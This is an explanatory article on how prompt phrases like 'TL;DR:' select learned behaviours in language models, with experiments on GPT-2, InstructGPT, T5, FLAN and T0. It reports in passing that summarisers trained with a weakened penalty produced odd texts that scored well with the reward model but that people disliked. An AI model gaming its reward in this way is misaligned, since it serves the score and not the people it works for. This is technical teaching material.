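# How prompt phrases such as "TL;DR" and "think step by step" trigger trained skills in language models

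## How a phrase in a prompt selects a behaviour

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called the prompt. Small additions to the prompt can change what kind of text it produces. "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), typed after a news article, tends to draw out a summary. "Think step by step", added to a maths problem, can draw out written working before the answer. A cue is a word or phrase that makes a particular learned behaviour more likely. It affects whether the model uses a skill it learned in training, but doesn't change the model itself.

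### Next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

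P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor depends on all the text before it, so adding any phrase to the prompt, even a pointless one, changes the conditions for every token that follows.

Predicting text can teach a model to do tasks because people do tasks in text. Radford and colleagues found passages in GPT-2's training data where a writer quotes some French and then gives the English. A model that predicts the English well in such passages has begun to translate. The words around a task can then trigger that skill, though not always as the user expects. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, the prompt "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure was a second French sentence, which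 is a reasonable guess about how the text might continue. Putting the original sentence in quotation marks made a translation more likely, and so did the wording "Translate this French sentence to English". Using just "French:" on one line and "English:" on the next was even more reliable, because hardly anything except a translation could come next.

### Where a phrase gets its effect

A phrase can become tied to a behaviour at three stages of training, the first of which is pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as exposing a model to billions or trillions of examples, which produces a base model. A base language model has learned only to predict text, so a phrase's effect at this stage comes from how people use it in writing. If people usually type "TL;DR" just before a summary, a summary becomes the likely continuation.

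Instruction tuning is further training on examples that pair an instruction with a suitable response. People assemble these examples deliberately, so they can teach the model to respond to a phrase in a way that it would not have learned from web text.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or, for maths and code, an automatic check of the answer. A phrase gains an effect if responses that suit it receive higher rewards. A behaviour that is rewarded across many kinds of prompts may start to appear without the phrase, as with reasoning models, which write out their intermediate steps (a chain of thought) without being asked. The same words can therefore work for different reasons in two models, and a result from a base model may not hold for a chatbot.

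A prompt can also include a few solved examples before the new case, which is called few-shot prompting, or none, which is called zero-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on GPT-3 without changing the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. The paper leaves open whether the examples teach the model something or only help it recognise a task it already knows. Examples can also hurt performance, however. With the "French:/English:" layout, one solved example lowered the translation score of a mid-sized GPT-3 model, and Reynolds and McDonell found the model treating the example as an earlier part of the same story.

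Later training has reduced the need for examples in prompts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback improves zero-shot ability in particular, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

### The task-inference account

An idealised account of all this treats the model as if it first worked out which task the prompt calls for and then did that task:

P(output | input, cue) = sum over tasks of P(task | input, cue) × P(output | input, task)

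The probability of an output is a sum with one term for each task the model might do. Each term is the probability that the model does the task multiplied by the probability that the task yields that output. The cue appears only in the first factor.

Take an invented case. The input is a news article, and a model might do one of three things with it.

| Task | Probability without the cue | Probability with the cue | Chance of a good summary if the model does this task |
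|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Write a reader's comment | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Summarise | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Six in ten of the summaries the model writes are good, with or without the cue. Without the cue, it writes a summary with probability 0.05, so the probability of a good summary is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. With the cue, it writes one with probability 0.90, so the probability of a good summary is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. The score rises eighteenfold because the model writes summaries more often, not because it has become better at summarising.

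Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strong a phrase must be to do this. The odds on a task after the cue equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as likely the cue is before that task as before anything else. In the example, the odds on "summarise" go from 1:19 to 9:1, so the cue has to be 171 times as likely before a summary as before anything else. "TL;DR:" could plausibly be that strong, since people seldom type it for any other purpose. A phrase only ten times as likely before a summary would raise the task's probability to about 0.34 and the score to about 0.21. Two phrases that mean much the same to a human reader can therefore produce very different scores, even though the model's skill at the task is unchanged.

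*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) works out the Bayesian version for few-shot prompts. In its example, the prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Such a list is unusual text, but short biographies tend to run from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that has learned this pattern can recognise it in the pairs. The paper calls the hidden pattern behind a document a "concept", and compares the right concept with its rivals. After n examples, a rival's weight relative to the right concept is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles below zero for every rival, their relative weights shrink towards zero as examples accumulate, and only the right concept still counts. This happens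 when each example provides more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural joins between examples.

Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on artificial documents built from five concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, but not when the training documents came from a single concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, or when the prompts used concepts absent from training.

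The proof assumes that the language model matches its training distribution exactly, and that hidden Markov models (simple random processes that move between unseen states) generated the documents, which is not how people write. The equation describes only the model's behaviour, and does not require the network to store a list of tasks with a probability for each. Evidence about how a phrase affects the network's internal activity has to come from examining that activity directly.

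The equation predicts a real model's outputs well in at least one setting. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a given personality. Their version of the equation adds the log of the prior odds to the log of the evidence from the prompt. This gives an S-shaped curve, in which the probability changes little at first, then switches rapidly, then levels off. Predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personalities. However, the questions allowed only "yes" or "no", and the evidence consisted of worked examples. A two-word cue is a different kind of evidence, so the result supports the account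 for short phrases only by analogy.

### Where selection runs out

If a prompt works by selecting a task the model has learned, it should fail when the model never learned the task. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) studied this with small networks trained to predict flips from coins of every possible bias. In theory, putting a long enough run of flips in front can make an ideal predictor behave almost perfectly for one coin with a bias of 0.2, because that coin was among the training tasks. No such prefix makes it behave perfectly for an even mixture of two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, because more flips push the predictor towards a single bias, when it should start by treating both biases as equally likely. Changing the network's weights can make it handle the mixture.

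A prompt also cannot teach an ideal predictor a task that differs substantially from everything in its training. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which tasks differ that much for a large modern model, since nobody has a list of what its training data contained. They add that real models may depart from the Bayesian ideal for reasons that include limited data and imperfect training.

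Even when a model has learned a task, the most obvious cue for it may not be the best. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) considers how to prompt a predictor to produce 70% heads. The most effective prompt is not always a sequence with 70% heads, though that is the natural choice. The best sequence depends on the training distribution, which users rarely know, and it can look untypical of the task. For language models, the equivalent would be a task whose plain English name is a mediocre cue for it.

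A few-shot prompt can teach a model a task as well as select a behaviour it already has. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning one by changing the labels in the examples. Random labels, such as "negative" on a glowing film review, show what the task is about but give no reliable information on how to do it. Abstract labels, such as numbers assigned afresh for each prompt, force the model to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of text. Across 16 classification datasets and three families of models, accuracy with random labels was above chance even for the smallest models and stayed roughly flat as models grew. The smallest GPT-3 beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with model size and with the number of examples. With 16 examples, the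 largest GPT-3 did as well with abstract labels as with correct, natural ones.

Large models can learn a new mapping from examples in a prompt, though Pan and colleagues say this might itself be a subtler form of recognition. A short cue such as "TL;DR:" can prompt a model to summarise, but it contains no examples from which the model could learn how. The selection account therefore fits short phrases better than it fits prompts full of examples.

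### Capability and elicitation

A capability is something a model can do under some prompt or after light training, even if other prompts don't produce it. Elicitation is getting the model to show a capability, by prompting or further training. In the invented example, the 0.60 is the capability, and the cue elicits it by raising the 0.05 to 0.90.

A test score combines how often a model tries to summarise with how well it does so. Another model might summarise three times in ten without a cue but write a good summary in only one attempt out of ten. It would also score 0.03. If a cue raised the probability of "summarise" to 0.90 in both models, the first would score 0.54 and the second only 0.09, because the first is much better at summarising.

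Reynolds and McDonell recommend reporting results both with and without the cases where the model never attempted the task. They had noticed that in many of GPT-3's zero-shot translation failures, the model carried on in French or printed blanks as if for a student to fill in, instead of translating badly. Leaving out non-attempts would separate the two invented models, at 0.60 against 0.10, without a cue. Telling a failed attempt from a non-attempt is easy for translation but much harder for a multiple-choice question, where every answer looks like an attempt.

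Researchers have no settled definition of what a model "can" do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the skill. For translating single French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. This definition excludes skills that only further training would reveal.

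*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter test. It counts a capability as present if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or an intervention on the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. Suppose a skill appears after one exact string of words and vanishes when someone rewords it. Greenblatt and colleagues would say that the model has the skill, but under the stricter test it is not present, though it might still be latent. The looser definition is safer for judging whether a model could do something dangerous, since one working prompt is enough. The stricter test is more relevant when the question is whether a product will work for people who phrase things in their own way.

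One good result under a reasonable prompt shows that a model has the skill. A model that fails may still have it, because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, a prompt that nobody has found might do better.

### What to compare a cue with

Most experiments on cues keep the model and test items the same and vary the template, the standard wording into which each item is inserted. The meaning of a result depends on what the cue is compared with.

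Comparing a model's output with and without a cue measures the cue's total effect. GPT-2's summaries, for instance, scored 6.4 points lower when Radford and colleagues left out "TL;DR:". That difference shows that the cue had an effect, but not which property of the cue was responsible.

Comparing a cue with a paraphrase tests whether the cue's effect comes from its meaning or from its exact wording and layout. Reynolds and McDonell scored zero-shot French-to-English translations by BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. On the GPT-3 model called Curie, the prompt format from the original GPT-3 tests scored 18.7. The bare "French:/English:" layout scored 33.3, and a sentence introducing a "masterful French translator" scored 32.9. Both beat the original format with ten solved examples, which scored 27.9. On the smaller Babbage model, the translator sentence scored higher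 than the bare layout, 26.5 to 23.5. The paper reports only average scores on one task, but the gap is large enough that it is hard to treat 18.7 as a measure of how well Curie could translate.

Any added text changes the prediction, so comparing a cue with an irrelevant phrase of similar length helps isolate the effect of the cue's meaning. In the summarising test, the prompt without a cue stops at the article's last sentence. Adding "TL;DR:" marks the end of the article and also names what should follow, while a line reading "Tuesday:" would only mark the end. Reynolds and McDonell found that a line break after the French sentence was enough to make an English translation more likely. If "Tuesday:" produced half the gain of "TL;DR:", half of that gain would not come from asking for a summary.

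## "TL;DR:" as a cue for summarising

### The GPT-2 experiment

Radford and colleagues tested "TL;DR:" on a standard dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles, each paired with a short summary written by a person. They added the phrase after each article and had the largest GPT-2 model, with about 1.5 billion weights, generate 100 tokens. They took the first three sentences it wrote as the summary. GPT-2 was a base model, and the prompt contained no solved examples.

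The software picked each token at random from the model's two most probable options, a method known as top-k sampling with k = 2. Compared with always taking the most probable token, this reduced repetition and encouraged less copying from the article.

The scores come from ROUGE, a family of measures that compare a summary with a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both summaries, with gaps allowed. Suppose the human wrote "police closed the bridge" and the model wrote "police shut the bridge". Three of the four words match, so ROUGE-1 is 75. Only one of the three word pairs matches, so ROUGE-2 is 33. ROUGE-L is 75, because "police", "the" and "bridge" appear in the same order in both. Radford and colleagues averaged the three measures.

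| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained summariser at the time | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| Older neural network trained to summarise | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
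| GPT-2 without the phrase | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

The model and the articles were the same in both GPT-2 rows, so the phrase accounts for the 6.4-point difference. The score without the phrase is still well above zero, probably because text that merely continues an article reuses many of its names and words.

Even with the phrase, though, GPT-2 summarised poorly. Its average ROUGE score was only 0.42 points higher than that of three sentences chosen at random from the article, and its ROUGE-2 score was lower. Copying the article's first three sentences scored ten points higher than GPT-2 on average. ROUGE is a little unfair to GPT-2 here, because the human-written summaries in this dataset borrow heavily from the articles' wording, which copied sentences keep exactly.

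The summaries also had obvious faults. One article opens with a Yemeni grandmother, Amina Ali Qassim, describing the night missiles hit her village. The human summary is about her family's flight. GPT-2's summary is fluent and on topic, but it covers Yemen's civil war and more than two months of Saudi bombing and leaves out the family. In another summary, a submarine could be used for "diving, snorkelling and even snorkel diving". Radford and colleagues, who called GPT-2's summarising "rudimentary", noticed that the summaries often concentrated on the last part of the article, which is a problem with news because reporters usually put the main facts first. The summaries also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt.

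Radford and colleagues did not try "Summary:" or "In short," on the same articles, so it is unclear whether "TL;DR:" was a better cue than other phrases that announce a summary.

### Where GPT-2 could have learned the phrase

"TL;DR" began as a reader's complaint about a long post. Writers then began using it to label their own summaries, often at the end of a post. This is common on the discussion site Reddit. In 2017 Völske and colleagues published a dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a summary by its author. Posts like these give language models examples of summarising to learn from.

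Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, rather than on Reddit posts themselves. They kept only links that had received at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes, which gave them about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Many blogs and forums also use "TL;DR", so the phrase very probably appeared in those documents, followed by summaries.

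That is an inference, because the paper doesn't count how often the phrase appears in the training data and, unlike for translation, gives no examples from it. Searching the training data for "TL;DR" would show how often a summary followed. Retraining the model without those passages would be a stronger test, because it would show whether the cue still worked.

GPT-2 could have learned to summarise from "TL;DR" even if the phrase was uncommon in its training data. Radford and colleagues had tried to remove pages in other languages, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the data, roughly one part in 4,000. GPT-2 could still crudely translate French into English, scoring 11.5 on BLEU when the prompt included example pairs. A modest number of summaries labelled "TL;DR" could likewise have been enough for crude summarising.

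### Training on Reddit summaries

A year later, another OpenAI team deliberately trained models on the phrase. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) took the dataset that Völske and colleagues had built and filtered it to 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two-thirds of these posts were about relationships.

The team chose Reddit over the CNN and Daily Mail articles partly because copying the opening sentences of a news article works so well as a summary. The people they hired to judge summaries preferred an article's first three sentences to the dataset's human-written summary. This weakens the GPT-2 scores as a measure of quality, because ROUGE measured similarity to those human-written summaries.

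Training began with ordinary imitation: the model learned to predict the summaries that Reddit users had written. Next, the hired judges, called labellers, compared pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one. Stiennon and colleagues used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives a summary y of a post x a score r(x, y). The difference between two scores predicts which summary a labeller will choose:

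P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summarising model to earn a high total reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here π_RL(y | x) is the probability of the summary under the model in training, and π_SFT(y | x) is its probability under the earlier model that had only imitated Reddit users. The second term penalises drift from that earlier model. With β at 0.05, as in the main runs, a summary that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.12 points. Without a restraint like this, a model can produce odd texts that score well with the reward model but people dislike. Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen when they weakened the penalty too far.

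Labellers compared models' summaries with the Reddit users' own. They preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human preferences, 61% of the time, and those from a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. Summaries from a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion weights were preferred about 65% of the time, even after a correction for their greater length.

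Every prompt format in the study ended in "TL;DR:", including those for news and for base models that had not practised summarising, so the phrase cannot explain why one model beat another. Training made the summaries better in this study, whereas GPT-2's skills were fixed and the cue changed how often it attempted a summary.

The larger preference-trained model had trained only on Reddit posts, but its skill carried over to news articles. Given an article followed by "TL;DR:", it did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were much shorter.

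Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE scores with their labellers' choices. For pairs of summaries from the imitation-only models, the summary with the higher ROUGE score was the one labellers preferred about 57% of the time. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, for pairs from a preference-trained model.

### From the phrase to plain instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to instructions of all kinds. Starting from GPT-3, they produced a family of models called InstructGPT. Their tests still used "TL;DR:" for summarising news articles and Reddit posts, with a prompt that was just the text followed by the phrase. The results table has the same twelve numbers for news as for Reddit, almost certainly because of a copying error, so the scores are of little use.

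The paper lists invented prompts modelled on what users typed. The InstructGPT examples include a news article followed by "Tl;dr:", the instruction "Summarize this for a second-grade student:", and a request to summarise a customer service chat and state any complaints. In one of the examples for the original GPT-3, the text is followed by the line "I summarized the above as:". Users of the base model had to set up a document in which a summary would naturally come next, instead of just asking for one as they could with InstructGPT.

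Instruction-following models also made up less information. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

By 2022, a plain request could produce summaries that readers preferred to those of specialised systems. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) gave an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model an article followed by "Summarize the above article in N sentences." Its summaries met the length limit 98% of the time. Goyal and colleagues compared the model with BRIO, a leading system trained on news summaries, and T0, a model trained on many tasks using various templates, including "TL;DR:".

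Three readers compared the summaries for each of 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022. A majority of readers chose GPT-3's summary as the best, or joint best, for 58% of the CNN articles, compared with 36% for BRIO and 8% for T0. On the BBC articles, GPT-3 got 57%, T0 30% and BRIO 20%. Readers' preferences varied a good deal, and all three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles.

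ROUGE scores favoured BRIO, even though readers preferred GPT-3's summaries. On articles from the older datasets, GPT-3 scored 31.9 on ROUGE-1 for CNN and 38.7 for the Daily Mail, while BRIO scored 38.5 and 49.3. GPT-2 had scored 29.3 in 2019 for the two newspapers together, so GPT-3's CNN score was less than three points higher, although GPT-2's summaries were muddled and GPT-3's were the ones readers liked best. ROUGE can show that a cue has changed a model's behaviour, but it is a poor measure of how good the summaries are. GPT-2's garbled details are better evidence of its weakness than its average ROUGE score of 21.40.

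The improvement since 2019 cannot be credited to the new wording, because the model was also far larger and had been through instruction tuning, and Goyal and colleagues did not try "TL;DR:" on it. The instruction clearly did let users control the summary, by setting the number of sentences or giving a keyword, such as a person's name, to focus on. In a separate test with such keywords, readers preferred GPT-3 to a specialised system for about 70% of the article–keyword pairs. More abstract requests worked less well. When asked about the defendants in a legal story, GPT-3 listed several people, although the only defendant was Donald Trump.

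### What the phrase brings besides brevity

Authors usually add "TL;DR:" to their own text, so the words most likely to follow it are in the author's voice. "Summarise in one sentence" also calls for something short, but a request like that usually comes from someone other than the author.

In one of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues reproduce, a 20-year-old man wants advice before his first proper date, at the beach. His own summary is a string of fragments that includes the word "terrified" and ends by asking what to bring and what to do. The 6.7-billion-weight model trained on human preferences also wrote in the first person, asked for tips and finished "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!" A typical answer to "Summarise in one sentence" would be more like this invented one: "A 20-year-old man asks for advice about a first date at the beach." That sentence describes his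 request, whereas the model's summary makes the request itself and could be posted in place of the original.

Training had encouraged this, because Stiennon and colleagues told labellers to consider whether a summary served the same purpose as the post and matched its style. These criteria counted for less than accuracy and clarity, and for news articles labellers were told to worry less about purpose. *RLTHF* (2025) reuses the criteria almost word for word in a prompt for choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post.

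Models trained on Reddit summaries can also pick up Reddit's offensive language. Stiennon and colleagues removed the more profane summaries before training, but still warned that their models could produce offensive or biased text. *HAEPO* (2025) trains two small models on the same source and measures how long their summaries are and how often they contain profanity.

However, the phrase does not always produce slang or the word "I". GPT-2's summaries of news articles were in the formal third person of a news report. This fits the idea that "TL;DR:" tends to preserve the voice of the text above it, giving a chatty summary after a chatty post and a formal one after a formal article. None of these experiments tested the idea directly. A direct test would run both wordings on the same posts with the same model and count features such as first-person pronouns and slang.

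A chatbot may need a separate instruction to write in the voice of the author whose text it is summarising. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which studies replacing prompt cues with changes to a model's internal activity, contrasts "TL;DR:" with "Elaborate:". Both prompts begin with an instruction to take the author's role and write in the first person, so the two cues differ only in whether they call for a short or a long version.

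Models don't necessarily write TLDRs as experts would. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected short comments that biomedical researchers had written beside entries in their reference lists, and had several open models write TLDRs from the papers' abstracts. Some models wrote summaries much like the human ones, but the models generally kept closer to the abstract's vocabulary and structure than the researchers did.

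### Comparisons of wordings in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly compare one prompt with another, since current chatbots will summarise when asked in almost any words. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (Aly, Soliman and AbdelAziz, 2025) tested zero-shot and few-shot prompts on news, chat conversations and scientific papers. Scores varied noticeably with the prompt's design, the model and the type of text. The six models were already old by then, with three from the Llama 2 family released in 2023. The scores came from ROUGE and another automatic measure of similarity to a human-written summary.

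The position of the request within the prompt can matter too. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) reports a test in which models were told to write English summaries of fact-checking articles in many languages. The two smallest models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, often wrote in the article's language instead. They did this more when the instruction came before the article, which made their ROUGE scores very low. Putting the instruction after the article improved the scores significantly. Larger models were better at keeping to English. "TL;DR:" conventionally follows the text, so it already puts the request in the better position.

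Other comparisons vary how much the request specifies. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compares "Summarise this." with a prompt that describes the reader as a smart computer science student without expert knowledge, limits the summary to 100 words and asks for one paragraph on the main idea and why it matters. Another version makes the model ask three questions about what the user wants before it starts. "TL;DR:" leaves the audience, length, format and focus to the model.

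Adding detail to a summarization prompt helps, but perhaps not by much. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares a one-sentence instruction with a longer prompt that includes guidance on the subject area, standards for a good summary and a required format. It tests five models on five datasets, judging their summaries against human-written ones. With the detailed prompt, the human summary won on informativeness 71% of the time and on faithfulness to the source 68% of the time. With the one-sentence prompt, those figures rose to 75% and 74%. On coherence, the human summaries won no more than half the time with either prompt.

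## Fine-tuning that ties instructions to tasks

GPT-2 learned the link between "TL;DR:" and summaries from the way people used the phrase on the web. Developers can also create such a link deliberately by attaching a phrase to training examples that all call for the same kind of output. Some early systems used one fixed label for each kind of text or task. Instruction tuning replaced these labels with ordinary requests, worded in many ways.

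### Fixed labels

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model on text labeled with what they call control codes. The model, also named CTRL, has 1.63 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-2. Most codes name the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. During pretraining, every chunk of 256 or 512 tokens began with the code for its source, so the model learned to predict each token from the code as well as the earlier tokens.

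In illustrative, unscored examples, CTRL continues the same opening words differently under different codes. Given "A knife" under the code Horror, it wrote about a scream and a spider digging into a woman's foot. Under Reviews, it continued with "is a tool and this one does the job well" and added a rating of 4.0. "My neighbor is" led to "a jerk and I don't know what to do" under Relationships, and to a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal. A few codes set a task, such as answering questions or translating.

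CTRL can also rank the codes by how likely each one makes a given sentence. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three include the code for a Reddit forum about conspiracies. Without the full stop, that code drops out of the top three, and the code for a forum that offers simple explanations comes first.

Fixed labels cover only what the developers chose to label. CTRL has about 50 codes. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which proposes a rival way to control a model's output, could find CTRL codes for only five of its seven test topics, with none for military or space. CTRL always has a code in front of its text, so there is no result for the model without one.

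T5, a Google model, used labels in fine-tuning instead. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, first trained it to fill in missing stretches of web text, then gave it tasks in which every input begins with a short prefix. One of the training pairs comes from a Daily Mail article about two Belgian footballers:

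- **Input:** "summarize: marouane fellaini and adnan januzaj continue to show the world…", followed by the rest of the article
- **Target output:** "the belgian duo took to the dance floor on monday night…", followed by the rest of the summary

Training makes the target more likely given the input, so a prefix need not make sense as an instruction. The prefix "cola sentence:" leads the model to label a sentence's grammar "acceptable" or "not acceptable" only because the training examples for that task came from a dataset named CoLA.

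Raffel and colleagues found that changing the exact wording of a prefix had little effect, so they did not test many alternatives. That finding applies to choosing a prefix for training, when almost any distinctive wording will do. If a user changes the prefix after training, no training pair has linked the new wording to the task. Omitting the prefix makes the task ambiguous, because "That is good." could need translating into German, French or Romanian. The omission should matter less for a version of T5 fine-tuned on a single task, since all its training inputs had the same prefix and were paired with only one kind of output.

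### Many wordings for each task

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) created FLAN by further training a base model with 137 billion weights on 62 datasets. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. To test FLAN on unfamiliar tasks, they sorted the datasets into 12 groups and trained separate versions, each without the group it would be tested on. Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when it used the template that did best on separate practice data.

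Wei and colleagues tested whether this gain depended on the instructions or only on practice with many tasks. They trained two other versions on the same examples without instructions. One trained on only the bare input, such as "The dog runs.", and the French output. The other also had a label naming the task and dataset, "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]", before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on four groups of unfamiliar tasks. The bare-input version may have done worse because the test used instructions and its training had not, but the labelled version did worse even when the test used labels of the same kind.

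T0, the model that summarised news less well than GPT-3 in Goyal and colleagues' study, came from a similar project. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, invited researchers to contribute templates and encouraged them to vary the style. Thirty-six people contributed to a collection that reached 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. T0 itself, an 11-billion-weight model based on T5, trained on part of the collection. These are some of its templates for summarising:

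| Wording | Position | What the model sees | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise the article:" | Before the text | News article | Summary |
| "Extract key points from the article based on which the stock market could react:" | Before the text | News article | Summary |
| "To sum up this dialog:" | After the text | Chat conversation | Summary |
| "TL;DR:" | After the text | First sentence of a news article | Headline |
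| "In a nutshell," | After the text | First sentence of a news article | Headline |
| "Generate a story from key plot points:" | Before the text | Summary | News article |

Sanh and colleagues credit the "TL;DR:" template to the GPT-2 paper, but T0 learned to follow the phrase with a terse headline instead of a chatty, Reddit-style summary. One training example pairs a sentence about Australia's trade figures with the headline "australian current account deficit narrows sharply".

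Instructions can also lower a model's accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a description, T0's median accuracy was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% without them. The task already looks like unfinished text, which a model can complete without being asked. Similarly, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks of this general kind.

### How the number of wordings affects scores

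Sanh and colleagues tested whether training on more wordings makes a model less dependent on any one of them. They trained versions of T0 with different numbers of wordings per dataset, keeping the datasets and the number of training steps the same. They scored each version on 11 datasets from types of task absent from training, using several wordings for each. The median score shows how well a typical wording does, and the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, shows the spread.

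Even one template per dataset could raise scores substantially above those of the model before instruction tuning, though it did not consistently narrow their spread. Adding more templates usually raised scores further and narrowed the spread.

| Change in templates per dataset | Median rose | Spread narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to an average of 5.7 | 8 of 11 datasets | 7 of 11 datasets |
| From 5.7 to 8.03, adding ones that change the task | 9 of 11 datasets | 8 of 11 datasets |

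The second increase added templates like the one that asks for a story based on a summary, so it changed the tasks the model was trained on as well as the wording of the requests.

Adding training datasets did less to narrow the spread in scores between wordings. Sanh and colleagues increased the number from 39 to 49 and then to 55, and tested on five datasets not used in training. The median score rose on all five each time, but the spread narrowed on only one after the first increase and two after the second. Some wordings always scored poorly, so the gap widened as the others improved.

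A narrow spread can also mean that nearly every wording fails. Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten wordings of the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One wording scored 58.8%. The other nine had a spread of only 1.28 points, but their median was 52.96%, little better than guessing.

The benefit of extra wordings may not carry over to other training mixtures. Wei and colleagues found that adding templates made a negligible difference to FLAN. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their results differed because their templates varied more in length and style, but they did not test this explanation.

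### Wordings the model has not seen

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested how accurate models are when users phrase instructions in their own way. They collected 319 instructions for standard tests from 36 graduate students in language processing, and compared them with instructions from each model's own training data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over two sets of tests, one of exam-style questions and one of mixed tasks. Flan-T5 is T5 after instruction tuning on a larger version of FLAN's data, T0++ is T0 with more training datasets, and Alpaca is an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA.

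| Model (billions of weights) | Wordings from training | New wordings | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (3) | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 (11) | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++ (11) | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca (7) | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca (13) | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

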